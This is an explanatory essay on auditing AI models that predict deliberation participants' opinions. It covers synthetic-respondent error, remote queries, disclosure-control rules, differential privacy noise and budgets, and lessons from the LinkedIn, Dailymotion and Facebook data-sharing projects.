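An auditor can also test a published rule with simulated participants. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) ran about 17,000 simulations of a rule that chooses which arguments each voter sees. When attackers flooded the system with near-identical arguments, the share of available reasons that voters saw fell from 0.81 to 0.34 under one setting of the rule but only to 0.44 under another. These results show how the rule handles particular inputs and don't depend on what any real person thinks.

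Checking the accuracy of predictions requires the original participants' records. Synthetic responses cannot replace them because they are also predictions, and if the model that generates them shares a misconception with the model being audited, the audit will miss the resulting error.

Two studies by the polling firm Verasight show how far generated responses can be from real ones. In 2025, Morris described 1,500 real survey respondents to GPT-4o-mini and compared the answer it generated for each with the person's real answer. The model's figures for approval of President Trump were off by an average of 4 points per answer option. But it put disapproval among Black respondents at 85 per cent when the real figure was 70, and it predicted that about 20 per cent of the people who disapproved of Trump supported him.

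*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) made a stronger attempt, using GPT-5.4 and 1,000 synthetic people built from census records and earlier surveys. Across 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points overall, but between 10 and 14 points when Democrats, Republicans and independents were measured separately. The synthetic sample was within about 2 points on Trump approval, which pollsters ask about constantly, but off by almost 13 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela. New statements about a local issue are probably more like the Venezuela question.

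Generating more synthetic records barely reduces the error. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 synthetic people to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) explains that the model's error is a bias, which a margin of error calculated from the synthetic sample doesn't include. An auditor with a million synthetic records could therefore report a tiny margin of error around a wrong answer.

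The auditor also can't simply correct for a known bias, because the direction of the error changes with the question and the method. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that models exaggerate how much people's demographics determine their answers. Political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. In contrast, the synthetic Democrats and Republicans in Morris and colleagues' study gave answers that were too close to an even split. Without real responses, an auditor can't tell which way the error goes.

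Simulating the discussion itself adds another source of error. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, matched 100 human groups with groups of AI agents, giving each agent one participant's pre-discussion answer. In the two closest comparisons, the agent groups' rate of full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points higher than the human groups'. About a fifth of the human participants never posted anything, while the agents almost always did.

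### Going back to the participants

Only the original participants' responses can show how often the model was wrong about them, whether it was wrong more often for one group, and whether its mistakes led the process to ignore somebody's views. The operator's records contain those responses for statements that participants have already rated, but none exist for statements that a model wrote afterwards. Fish and colleagues note that their first 100 participants never saw the generated statements, so nobody knows how they would have rated them.

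Held-out responses to earlier statements are an imperfect substitute, because new statements are chosen for their high predicted ratings. Suppose five drafts all have a true average rating of 3.0, and the model's estimate of each average has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the five estimates will be about 3.35 on average. A model that is unbiased on ordinary statements can therefore still overrate the ones that reach the slate.

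Checking those predictions requires asking the participants, which is feasible at scale, at least while they are still taking part. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes a project in which more than 2,500 Americans discussed issues in their own words and voted on propositions generated from participants' contributions.

Peng and colleagues later invited the people behind their digital twins to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was only 0.20. The main tests used GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall. The researchers published the answers but withheld the identifiers needed to contact anyone. A deliberation operator could likewise send out the auditor's questions without revealing who received them, provided it had asked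 participants for contact details. It could not do this for a Polis conversation that recognises people only by a cookie.

Opinions also change between surveys, so the follow-up should repeat a few statements that participants have already rated. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes studies that divide a model's accuracy by people's consistency with their own earlier answers. For the twins' original dataset, this raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.88, which implies that people's repeat answers matched their earlier ones with an accuracy of only about 0.82. An auditor should report accuracy both before and after the adjustment, because dividing by consistency raises the model's score most for groups whose answers are least stable.

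Some participants won't reply to a follow-up, and they may be harder to predict than those who do. Unlike in a survey of strangers, the auditor can check for this bias, because the operator already holds votes from both groups. If the people in the earlier example split in the same way, the error rate on their old votes would be 16 per cent among those who replied and 23 per cent among the rest, which would reveal the bias. This check uses the records of people who never agreed to show them to an auditor, so the auditor needs a way to calculate the two rates without seeing the records.

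## How can an auditor question the data without receiving it?

In a remote query, an auditor sends a program to the operator's server and gets back only the result. Stray and Nonnecke (2023) recommended this method to the European Commission in *Remote Query Execution* for research on large online platforms. On a deliberation platform, an auditor could use it to compare error rates between participants who answered a follow-up and those who did not, without reading either group's votes.

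### A request from start to finish

The operator first publishes a description of its tables and some mock data, which are invented records in the same format as the real ones. The auditor writes a program and tests it on the mock data. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the model is wrong more often about some age groups than others. In pseudo-code, the program could be:

```
join predictions, held-out responses and age groups
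drop votes that the platform filled in automatically

for each participant:
    error_rate = wrong predictions / predictions checked

for each age group:
    n = number of participants
    if n < 10:
        print age group, "withheld"
    else:
        print age group,
              n rounded to the nearest 5,
              average error_rate rounded to a whole per cent
```

A prediction counts as wrong if it differs from the participant's actual vote (agree, disagree or pass). The program calculates each person's error rate, then averages the rates, so someone with 50 held-out votes counts no more than someone with five. An auditor who received a file without participant numbers could not calculate these individual rates. With a remote query, the program can use those numbers while they stay on the operator's server.

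A reviewer reads the program before it runs, because code can leak individual answers without printing them directly. For example, it could hide one person's votes in the last decimal places of an error rate, though rounding to a whole per cent would prevent that. Stray and Nonnecke accept that nobody can block every leak, so they would admit only vetted researchers, limit the size of outputs and log what those researchers do. They also argue that a program is easier to oversee than a written request for data, since it specifies exactly what the server will compute.

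The server then runs the approved program on the real records. A checker examines the result and releases it if nothing in it could reveal a person's answers. Finally, the operator logs the request, the program and the result. The operator should also log refused requests so that readers know which questions the auditor was unable to ask.

### The pilots at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

The main real-world example comes from the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, technology companies and civil society groups formed after a gunman killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook. Members wanted outsiders to study recommendation algorithms but struggled to agree on access to the platforms' data. In 2022 they launched the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, for which the nonprofit OpenMined built PySyft, software for querying data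 remotely. According to OpenMined's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, an entry in a UK government collection, four outside researchers had used it at LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion by the time the first phase ended in November 2023.

LinkedIn made about 70 million rows available. According to OpenDP, the project that develops the differential privacy software the researchers used, each row was the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. LinkedIn required the researchers to add noise to their results with this software. LinkedIn's data managers gave each query a privacy budget, which caps how much the results can reveal about any one person, so a smaller budget means more noise.

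*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers studied how activity on LinkedIn differed between industries and how the choice of algorithm affected job adverts. Technology, finance and law accounted for a share of posts two to three times their share of US employment. LinkedIn's members are not a cross-section of American workers, so this difference is not evidence of a biased algorithm. The researchers also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each algorithm spread its recommendations. The coefficient is 0 when every item gets the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 when a single item gets them all. It was 0.31 for LinkedIn's AI ranker and 0.28 for its traditional one. Each figure has an uncertainty of 0.02, so the two may not really differ.

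The Dailymotion results were clearer. The researchers analysed 10 million recommendation records to see how three algorithms treated violent and sexual material. The main algorithm, which handled 77 per cent of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of the company's "suggestiveness" score, while the other two recommended only videos scoring below 0.5. The main algorithm also gave 75 per cent of its recommendations to the top 10 per cent of videos. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the researchers found the algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

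It is less clear how Dailymotion protected its users. OpenMined's entry describes differential privacy as a requirement for all results, but Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion chose to approve each query by hand instead.

The mock data caused the most trouble. Wagh and colleagues say that the LinkedIn queries would have been impossible without mock data, but the mock data were smaller and tidier than the real data, which had long tails and many outliers. The researchers had to send repeated requests to find out what the real data looked like. In an audit with a fixed privacy budget, each of these requests would leave less of the budget for the audit's main questions.

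A deliberation operator could avoid some of this by including awkward cases in its mock data, such as participants with a single vote, statements that nobody opposed, and the agree vote that Polis automatically records for each statement's author. Wagh and colleagues also allow a few real records to serve as mock data. An operator should not do that with participants' political opinions, because the auditor can read all the mock data.

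The pilots show that companies can answer outsiders' questions about live systems without handing over the records. But most of the published accounts come from OpenMined, which built the software. The researchers also studied what the algorithms recommended, so they never had to compare a prediction about a person with that person's real opinion. And LinkedIn's table had 70 million rows, nearly 7,000 times the number of votes in the median Polis conversation. Noise that barely changes a result from a table that large could hide a large error in a group of 20 people.

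### How health researchers do it

Health researchers routinely use similar methods. A trusted research environment is a secure system where approved researchers can analyse sensitive records without taking them away. OpenSAFELY, which covers family doctors' records in England, is one of the strictest. The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind it, does not let researchers browse patient records even inside the system, because patients could be re-identified.

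Researchers write their code using randomly generated dummy data and must post it publicly before it runs on the real records. A public web page lists every job, who requested it and when. Results appear first in a secure viewing area, and at least two trained people check anything a researcher wants to take out. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most checks take under 30 minutes and most requests clear within seven days.

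A public log of every comparison would make a deliberation audit more trustworthy, because if an auditor made 50 comparisons and reported only the worst, readers could find the other 49. *SACRO*, a DARE UK project to automate part of the human checking of results, describes the usual two-person check as a significant expense and a possible bottleneck. A council running one conversation about a bus route may not have two trained checkers and would probably need to share them with other operators.

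### Giving approved researchers the individual answers

A looser arrangement is to publish the totals and give approved researchers the individual records. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, do this for a bank of 1,052 simulated people. They interviewed each real participant for about two hours, gave them surveys, and had a model answer the same questions in that person's place. In the November 2026 version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, simulations drawing on both interviews and surveys matched 72.8 per cent of participants' answers to a general social survey. When asked again two weeks later, participants gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time.

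Anyone can download the code and the aggregate results. Academic researchers can also use a data access process to get the simulated answers, a table of demographics and each participant's survey answers without names. The interviews and the simulations themselves are not public.

An approved researcher therefore has the three columns an audit needs: the prediction, the real response and the group. Park and colleagues report that accuracy differed by 5.2 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups, and that the consistency of participants' answers over two weeks differed by just as much. The model may therefore do worse for some groups partly because their answers are less stable. An outsider with the individual answers could check that explanation and examine groups that Park and colleagues did not report. But without the interviews, the outsider could not rerun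 the simulations to confirm that they produced the predictions in the file.

This arrangement would be riskier on a deliberation platform. The survey had 177 main questions, and a dozen known answers can be enough to single out a row among thousands, so participants' privacy depends on who is given access and how they behave. Strangers in a national sample may accept that more readily than neighbours discussing a local dispute. The survey participants also consented only to academic use, which could rule out an auditor working for a regulator or a newspaper. An operator that wants an audit should ask participants to consent to it before the conversation begins.

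### How small can a published group be?

Most output checking starts with a minimum count. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* requires researchers to remove any count of 7 or fewer and round the rest to the nearest 5. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* sets the limit at 10 for a research environment holding data from long-running British studies, and withholds zeros too. Northern Ireland's health data service, HBS (2026), also uses 10 but allows a zero where no other value was possible.

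Rules for protecting small counts can undermine each other. OpenSAFELY used to remove counts of 5 or fewer and then round the rest to the nearest 5. It changed this after realising that a published 5 could only mean 6 or 7. Now the smallest published count above zero is 10, which can mean anything from 8 to 12.

OpenSAFELY also tells researchers to recalculate totals after removing small numbers, so that readers cannot work out the hidden counts by subtraction. According to its *Updated disclosure control guidance*, it made rounding compulsory because its checkers cannot consider everything already published. Researchers who want to rerun a slightly different analysis may have to wait until enough patients have changed practices. Waiting would not help once a deliberation has closed, because its list of participants no longer changes. The auditor should therefore finalize the group definitions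 before sending the first request.

These rules can hide the errors an auditor is looking for. Suppose a minority of 17 people, about 5 per cent of the median Polis conversation, all voted on one held-out statement. If the model was wrong about 12 of them, a reader who knows the group's size can work out by subtraction that it was right about five. On a strict reading of OpenSAFELY's rule, the operator must therefore withhold the result. It must also withhold the result if the model was wrong about only three, so the auditor could not tell an error rate of 71 per cent from one of 18 per cent. Apart from zero and 17, which the guidance also treats with caution, the operator could release the figure only if the model was wrong about eight or nine people. With a minimum of 10, it could not release even those figures.

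Rounding distorts the figures that remain. If the model was wrong about eight of the 17, rounding both numbers to the nearest 5 gives 10 out of 15, an error rate of 67 per cent instead of 47. For some rates, OpenSAFELY offers another method, which replaces each count with a value near the middle of a band of six. That gives 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent.

The pseudo-code avoids most of this by averaging each person's error rate over several statements. The average describes 17 people, so it meets the size rule, and the program rounds it only after the calculation. However, the average does not show the auditor which statements' responses the model predicted wrongly.

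Results for large groups can also reveal individual answers if the model was right about every member or wrong about every member. Suppose a statement allowed only "agree" or "disagree", and the audit found that the model was wrong about all 40 members of a church group who voted on it. Anyone who had seen the model's prediction for a member could reverse it to get the real vote. A rule based only on group size would allow this result to be released, so a checker also has to look for error rates of exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

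### Why free text is harder to check

A checker can compare a count with a threshold, but no such test exists for a sentence. According to *Qualitative Data*, a guidance page for output checkers, automatic tools can remove names and places from text but cannot yet deal with identifying details that depend on context. The statement about lorries mounting the kerb outside a bakery, for example, contains no name to remove. The page also notes that there are almost no guidelines for protecting confidentiality in such material. According to DARE UK's *Next-Gen Catalysts*, many trusted research environments exclude free text. One project it describes will explore whether language models can help staff find risky passages, with people still making the decisions.

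Excluding the text would limit a deliberation audit, because the model may have based its predictions on what participants wrote. An auditor who finds that the model is often wrong about older people will want to know whether, for example, they write less or use irony that the model misses.

As a partial solution, Stray and Nonnecke suggest sending a classifier (a program that sorts records into categories) along with the query. It could label each participant's text as long or short, or literal or ironic, on the operator's server and return only the predictions' error rate for each label. This can test explanations the auditor has already thought of, but it can't reveal unexpected ones.

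Error messages can also expose text by accident, since a program that crashes on an unusual comment may quote it. OpenSAFELY therefore has researchers check log files as well as results, and an operator should likewise check any error messages before sending them to an auditor.

### What the operator still controls

According to Beers and Toner, the company that owned the system could approve or refuse every question in OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025. A deliberation operator with that power could refuse a request for error rates by religion by saying that religion is too sensitive, and outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting its participants or its reputation. Beers and Toner want a legal fallback, and point to a proposed US act that would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

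A fixed menu of questions would speed up approval. Stray and Nonnecke think a standard interface is enough for simple averages, and error rates by age group are simple averages. But the operator would choose the questions, and could leave out questions about groups its model predicts badly.

Similar worries led a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory to conclude that this kind of access would endanger researchers' independence. Stray and Nonnecke reply that the group partly misunderstood its main example, the HathiTrust digital library, where researchers get their own virtual computer and can ask to see the full texts. That answers the objection for a library but helps less here, because an auditor of opinions is not supposed to see the underlying records.

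An operator that reviews the auditor's program also learns what the auditor suspects. An operator that receives a request about participants over 65 could correct the predictions for that group in the audited table and leave the live system unchanged. OpenMined has been working on features that would let researchers keep their code private, but somebody has to read the code to check that it does not leak anyone's answers. An independent reviewer could do this without telling the operator what the auditor is looking for. The auditor could also ask about many groups at once to hide which one matters, but this would use more of the privacy budget.

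If the operator also checks the results, it sees unfavorable ones first and could withhold them in the name of privacy. Fixing the size and rounding rules in advance and writing them into the program, as in the pseudo-code, makes withholding results harder to justify.

The operator also controls the records. Suppose the model was wrong on 200 of 1,000 held-out responses, and the operator deletes 120 of those 200 before the query runs. The program then correctly counts 80 errors in 880 responses and reports an error rate of 9 per cent instead of 20. Beers and Toner warn that owners could game an audit by deleting prediction logs or swapping in a different model. An auditor who knows how many responses the operator held out could catch the deletion by asking for the number of rows. That check would not work if the operator had instead replaced the 120 wrong predictions with right ones, because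 there would still be 1,000 rows.

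## What does differential privacy guarantee, and how much precision does it cost?

Minimum counts and rounding limit what each result reveals, but not what a reader can work out by combining several. Differential privacy limits both by having the operator add random noise to every figure before releasing it.

### The definition

Let D be the table behind an audit, and let D′ be the same table with all of one person's records added or removed. A program M that adds noise is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of tables and every set S of possible results,

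Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality must also hold with the tables swapped, so one person's data can't make any result much more likely or much less likely. At ε = 0.1, the probability of a result can change by about 10 per cent. At ε = 1 it can change by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 5 by a factor of 148.

*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) translates this into a participant's risk of harm. Suppose a woman's employer has a 1 per cent chance of coming to suspect her views on a strike even if the audit leaves her out. Including her at ε = 1 could raise that chance to at most 2.7 per cent.

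Differential privacy also limits how reliably an outsider can use the results to guess whether a particular person is in the data. If the outsider accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly guessing that someone is in the data, the chance of correctly identifying a person who is in it is at most about 8 per cent at ε = 0.5 and 14 per cent at ε = 1. At ε = 3, the formula for this limit gives 100 per cent, so it sets no limit.

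### The noise on a single count

The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one person's data can change the true result. If each participant has one held-out vote, adding or removing a participant changes the number of wrong predictions by at most 1, so Δ = 1.

The usual method for a single count is the Laplace mechanism. It draws noise x from a distribution with density

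(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε.

The noise has scale b and standard deviation √2 × b. It satisfies the definition because moving the true count by Δ changes the density at any published value by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε.

Suppose an audit covers 2,000 participants with one held-out vote each, and the model is wrong about 400 of them, or 20 per cent. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 wrong predictions, or 0.07 percentage points. If the 2,000 votes are a random sample of everything the model predicts, the sampling error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 2,000), or 0.894 percentage points. Adding the privacy noise raises the total error to only 0.897 points.

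The noisy count still protects participants well. An outsider might know whether the model was right about 1,999 of the participants, and think there is a 20 per cent chance that it was wrong about the last one. With an exact count, he could work out for certain whether it was. The noisy count can raise his estimate to 40 per cent at most.

Noise also protects against the subtraction that exposed a member of the tenants' association, whose rating of 1 was the difference between totals of 70 and 69. Removing a person can lower a total of five-point ratings by up to 5, so at ε = 1 each total gets noise with a standard deviation of about 7. The difference between the two totals then has a standard deviation of 10, which is too large for anyone to work out a rating between 1 and 5. But the noise also shifts the published average for the 20 members by about a third of a point.

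All this assumes the software works correctly. Kifer and colleagues report that many systems have had flaws in how they handle decimal numbers, and that outsiders can sometimes learn about the data from how long a query takes. Testing can show that a program breaks the guarantee but can't prove that the program keeps it, because the guarantee must hold for every possible pair of tables. Kifer and colleagues recommend publishing the code, since the protection doesn't depend on keeping the method secret.

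### What the guarantee leaves out

People can still learn about a group from results protected by differential privacy. In the earlier church group, the model was wrong about all 40 members, and anyone who saw its predictions could reverse them. At ε = 1 the operator might publish 39 or 41 instead of 40, and readers would still conclude that nearly every prediction was wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee, because they would have reached the same conclusion if any one member had stayed out of the audit.

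The protection weakens as more people share a secret. Kifer and colleagues note that a program that protects one person at ε protects a set of k people only at kε. A couple who always vote alike is therefore protected only at 2ε, and the group of 40 church members only at 40ε. Enough noise to hide the pattern in the church group would also hide it from the auditor. Since the audit is meant to find such patterns, an operator should not tell participants that the results will reveal nothing about people like them.

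### Fifty counts from the same votes

An analyst who could ask the same question 100 times, with new noise each time, could average the answers and cut the noise to a tenth. Evans, King and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy-Protected Data*, recommend storing each answer so that a repeated question gets the same noise. Storing answers doesn't help when the questions differ slightly, so the operator also needs to limit the total privacy loss across all questions.

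The simplest way to track the total privacy loss from several results is to add their values of ε. If one result can change the odds by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and another by at most e^ε₂, the two together can change them by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). This rule, called composition, makes a privacy budget possible.

Suppose the operator has 50 versions of its model, and the auditor wants an error count for each on the same 2,000 votes. One participant can affect all 50 counts, so the counts share one privacy budget. Splitting a total of ε = 1 equally gives each count ε = 0.02, which raises the noise from 1.4 wrong predictions to 71, or 3.5 percentage points. For an error rate of 20 per cent, the 95 per cent interval is 18 to 22 with sampling error alone and about 12 to 28 once the noise is included.

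Privacy loss doesn't add up in this way when the counts cover separate groups. If the auditor instead compares 50 neighbourhoods and everyone lives in just one of them, adding or removing a person changes only one count, so each count can use the full ε = 1. *Causal Inference with Corrupted Data* (2021) gives a formal version of this result for statistics about local areas. If nobody appears in two areas, the noise depends on the number of variables published for each area, not on the number of areas. Most of this advantage remains if the auditor also counts the same people by age and by religion. Each person then appears in three sets of counts, so each count gets a third of ε and its noise triples, however many groups there are.

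Gaussian noise, which follows the normal distribution, is better for large sets of overlapping counts. With Laplace noise, the sensitivity of 50 counts is the sum of the changes that one person can cause, which is 50. With Gaussian noise, it is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is √50, or about 7. In exchange, the operator accepts a small probability, δ, that the protection is weaker than ε implies:

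Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Evans and colleagues set δ below one divided by the number of people in the data. Otherwise, the definition could permit a program that picks one participant at random and publishes everything about them. With δ = 1/100,000, the Gaussian noise is about 35 wrong predictions per count under a standard conversion, half the Laplace noise. For fewer than about a dozen counts, Laplace noise is smaller.

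| Figures released with a total ε of 1 | Noise in wrong predictions | Noise in percentage points | Sampling error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One count of 2,000 people | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.9 |
| 50 counts of the same 2,000 people, Laplace | 71 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 50 counts of the same 2,000 people, Gaussian | 35 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 50 separate neighbourhoods of 40 people, Laplace | 1.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |

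Most deliberations are smaller than this. In the median Polis conversation, with 332 participants, Laplace noise of 71 wrong predictions amounts to 21 percentage points, more than the error rate the auditor is trying to measure. Small groups within a conversation are hard to audit for the same reason.

An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore decide which figures matter most. If the main error count in the 2,000-person audit got half the budget and the other 49 counts split the rest equally, the main count would have noise of 0.14 points and the others about 7 points each. Evans and colleagues compare this planning to designing a single expensive field experiment. The limit on queries discourages researchers from trying many analyses and reporting the most striking, but it also makes them less likely to notice something they weren't looking for.

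Kifer and colleagues say that when several auditors want to query the same data, the operator can make them share one privacy budget, or give each a separate budget and a contract that forbids them to exchange results. If three auditors each have a budget of ε = 1 and break that contract, the participants' guarantee weakens to ε = 3.

### Protecting a person or a single vote

Now suppose each of the 2,000 participants has 30 held-out votes instead of one, making 60,000 in total. If the operator defines D′ as the table with one vote added or removed, Δ = 1. If D′ is the table without one person, Δ = 30, because the model might be wrong about all 30 of that person's votes. Protecting a person therefore takes 30 times as much noise as protecting a single vote.

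For a single count at ε = 1, the noise from protecting each person is small enough for the auditor to accept. It is 42 wrong predictions out of 60,000 votes, or 0.07 percentage points. The choice between protecting each person and protecting each vote matters when 50 overlapping counts share the budget, because Laplace noise then adds 3.5 points to each count for the former and 0.1 for the latter.

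Vote-level protection is much weaker for participants. At ε = 1 per vote, someone with 30 votes has a combined ε of 30, so her votes together could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e³⁰, or about ten trillion. She could plausibly deny any single vote, but the guarantee would no longer meaningfully limit what the results reveal about her politics as a whole. Setting ε at 1/30 per vote would compensate, but the noise would then be as large as under person-level protection.

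How much more noise it takes to protect a whole person than to protect one judgment depends on what the auditor calculates. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas*, estimated the moral preferences of people who had judged what self-driving cars should do in accidents. They capped the size of each person's estimate before averaging. Protecting a whole person then took no more noise than protecting one judgment, because in the worst case changing one judgment could move that person's estimate from one limit to the other.

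The program in the previous section has a similar property. It averages the participants' error rates, so nobody can change the sum of the rates by more than 1, however many votes they cast. A participant with only one held-out vote can change the sum by 1 by changing that vote. If the audit includes such participants, both kinds of protection need the same noise, and the operator has no statistical reason to choose the weaker one.

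If the auditor needs a count of votes, the operator can cap how many it counts from each participant. Keeping at most ten votes per participant, chosen at random, reduces Δ from 30 to 10. Kifer and colleagues warn that the operator must not set the cap by looking directly at the data, because the choice would reveal something about the participants. Capping also gives the most active participants less weight, which biases the result if the model predicts their votes more or less accurately than other participants' votes.

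An operator can make vote-level protection sound stronger than it is by counting empty accounts. For example, it might promise strong protection for the 99 per cent of accounts with the fewest votes. Kifer and colleagues point out that adding 99 million empty accounts to a table of a million real users would leave every real user outside that 99 per cent. An auditor should therefore ask which accounts the operator counted.

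A commercial system can feasibly protect all of a person's data together. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* describes a tool for advertisers that does this, with a service that enforces the privacy budget. The US standards agency NIST says that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well, citing the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. To judge such a promise, a participant would need to know at least ε, δ, what counts as one unit of data, and whether ε covers every release or only one.

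### Who adds the noise

In the examples so far, the operator holds the real votes and adds noise to the totals. This is called the central model, and participants must trust the operator to protect the votes and add the noise. OpenDP's *The Local Model* contrasts this with the local model, in which each participant's device adds noise before sending anything.

Suppose the auditor sends 2,000 participants a new statement and asks whether they agree or disagree. At ε = 1, each device sends the true answer with probability e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent, and the opposite answer otherwise. Reversing an answer also reverses whether the prediction looks right. If the model is really wrong about 20 per cent of participants, it will appear wrong about

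0.20 × 0.73 + 0.80 × 0.27 ≈ 36 per cent.

The auditor knows the probabilities and can work back from 36 percent to 20 percent, but the random reversals add an error of about 2.1 percentage points, 30 times the central model's 0.07. Matching the central model would take about 1.8 million participants, because random errors from separate devices cancel out slowly as the number of participants grows.

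Wang and colleagues found the same order of accuracy in answers from up to 200 users of the Moral Machine website, who each judged 13 accident scenarios. Adding Laplace noise to the average gave the most accurate results, and having each person add it to their own estimate gave the least accurate. A third method, in which each person added noise to the calculation that produced their estimate, was in between, but it protected only single judgments.

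Companies that use local noise have often chosen larger values of ε. According to Wang and colleagues, Google's Chrome browser allowed an ε of up to 9 per user, and other researchers found that Apple's system could reach 16 per item per day, although Apple had claimed 1 to 2. These figures date from 2019 or earlier.

Local noise can't hide votes already on a deliberation platform from the operator, who has the originals. It makes more sense for a follow-up survey with new statements, where participants may not want the operator to learn their answers. At ε = 1, though, the results would be precise enough only in a large conversation.

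### What happened with Facebook's data

The largest relevant example is Facebook's URLs data set, a table of how people interacted with web links on the site. In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data with academics so they could study its effects on democracy. *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, an announcement by Facebook's academic partner, Social Science One, says the group accepted differential privacy to comply with Facebook's interpretation of privacy law.

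Kifer and colleagues, most of whom Facebook had hired as privacy advisers, describe how the company built the data set. Facebook first wanted researchers to query the records directly, but no available software could handle tables of that size with many rows per user. As a stopgap, it released counts of views, clicks, likes and other actions for each link, broken down by users' characteristics, and added Gaussian noise to each count.

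The noise protects individual actions rather than whole people. Facebook added enough of it that 99 per cent of users, who had taken relatively few actions, got protection similar to person-level privacy. Kifer and colleagues call this a "principled compromise" and say that an organisation using it shouldn't consider its work finished. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* says that researchers' attempts to re-identify users "will be thwarted". The definition doesn't support so broad a claim, especially for the most active 1 per cent of users.

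The table grew to more than 40 trillion cell values. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that the noise in the table can shrink, exaggerate or reverse estimates when researchers analyse it as if it were exact.

Shrinking is the easiest of these to see. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model's error rate rises with the share of over-65s in a neighbourhood, and the operator has added noise to those shares. If the true shares have a variance of 36 and the noise also has a variance of 36, half of the variation that the auditor sees is random. A regression will then find a slope half as steep as the real one. In general,

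observed slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + S²),

where V is the variance of the true values and S² the variance of the noise.

When a regression includes several variables, noise in one can reverse the sign of another's estimated effect. Suppose the model is often wrong about people who write little, and older people tend to write little. Suppose also that among people who write the same amount, the model is slightly better at predicting the older ones. If the measure of how much people write is noisy, the regression can't fully adjust for it, and the estimated effect of age will include some of the errors associated with writing little. The model may then appear worse at predicting older people.

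Evans and King correct for this using the known variance of the noise. In the neighbourhood example, the auditor would subtract 36 from the observed variance of 72 and double the slope. The margin of error would also roughly double, so the correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the lost precision. It works only if the operator publishes how much noise it added.

Simple totals need no such correction, because positive and negative noise tends to cancel out. But researchers have to keep values that look impossible, such as the negative click counts in Facebook's table. Replacing them with zeros would remove some of the negative noise while keeping all the positive noise. An auditor who receives a count of −1 wrong predictions should likewise keep it when adding groups together.

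For other calculations, no exact formula is available for removing the noise. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, had this problem with the weighted averages they used to study the news that liberals and conservatives read. They therefore checked that the totals they divided by were large compared with the noise. They also studied only the 1 per cent of websites with the most views, which accounted for over 77 per cent of views, because data on less popular sites would have been too noisy. An auditor who took the same approach on a deliberation platform would drop the least popular statements and the smallest groups.

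The worst documented distortion came from a different protection, Facebook's rule of including only links that users had shared publicly at least about 100 times. The rule was partly meant to keep private photo albums and payment pages out of the data. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared the data with a sample of Americans' clicks from Facebook on desktop computers. In December 2018, fake news sites received 10 per cent of clicks in Facebook's data but 2.5 per cent in the sample.

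They traced most of the difference to the threshold. Facebook's data included 84 per cent of the fake news links in the sample but only 23 per cent of the links that were not news. Allen and colleagues would prefer to drop the threshold and rely on noise alone, since a researcher can allow for noise of a known size but not for missing links. The same argument applies to the minimum counts that health researchers use, at least where the operator adds enough noise to make them unnecessary.

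### Noise and repeated testing

Noise helps the auditor by making it harder for an operator to fit its model to the held-out votes without making it better at predicting anyone else's. This can happen when the operator repeatedly tests the model on the same votes. Suppose 50 versions of a model all have a true error rate of 20 per cent and make independent mistakes. On 2,000 held-out votes, the best of them will appear to have an error rate of about 18 per cent by luck.

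An operator that receives exact scores can change one prediction, resubmit the model and see whether the number of errors goes up or down. After about 2,000 attempts, it would have a perfect score on an agree-or-disagree test without improving the model. With noise of 71 wrong predictions on each score, the operator could not detect a change of one.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) turns this into Thresholdout, a method for reusing a held-out test set. It compares a model's score on the developer's own data with its score on the held-out set. If the scores are close, the developer gets the score on its own data and learns almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer gets the held-out score with noise added, which uses up some of a limited budget.

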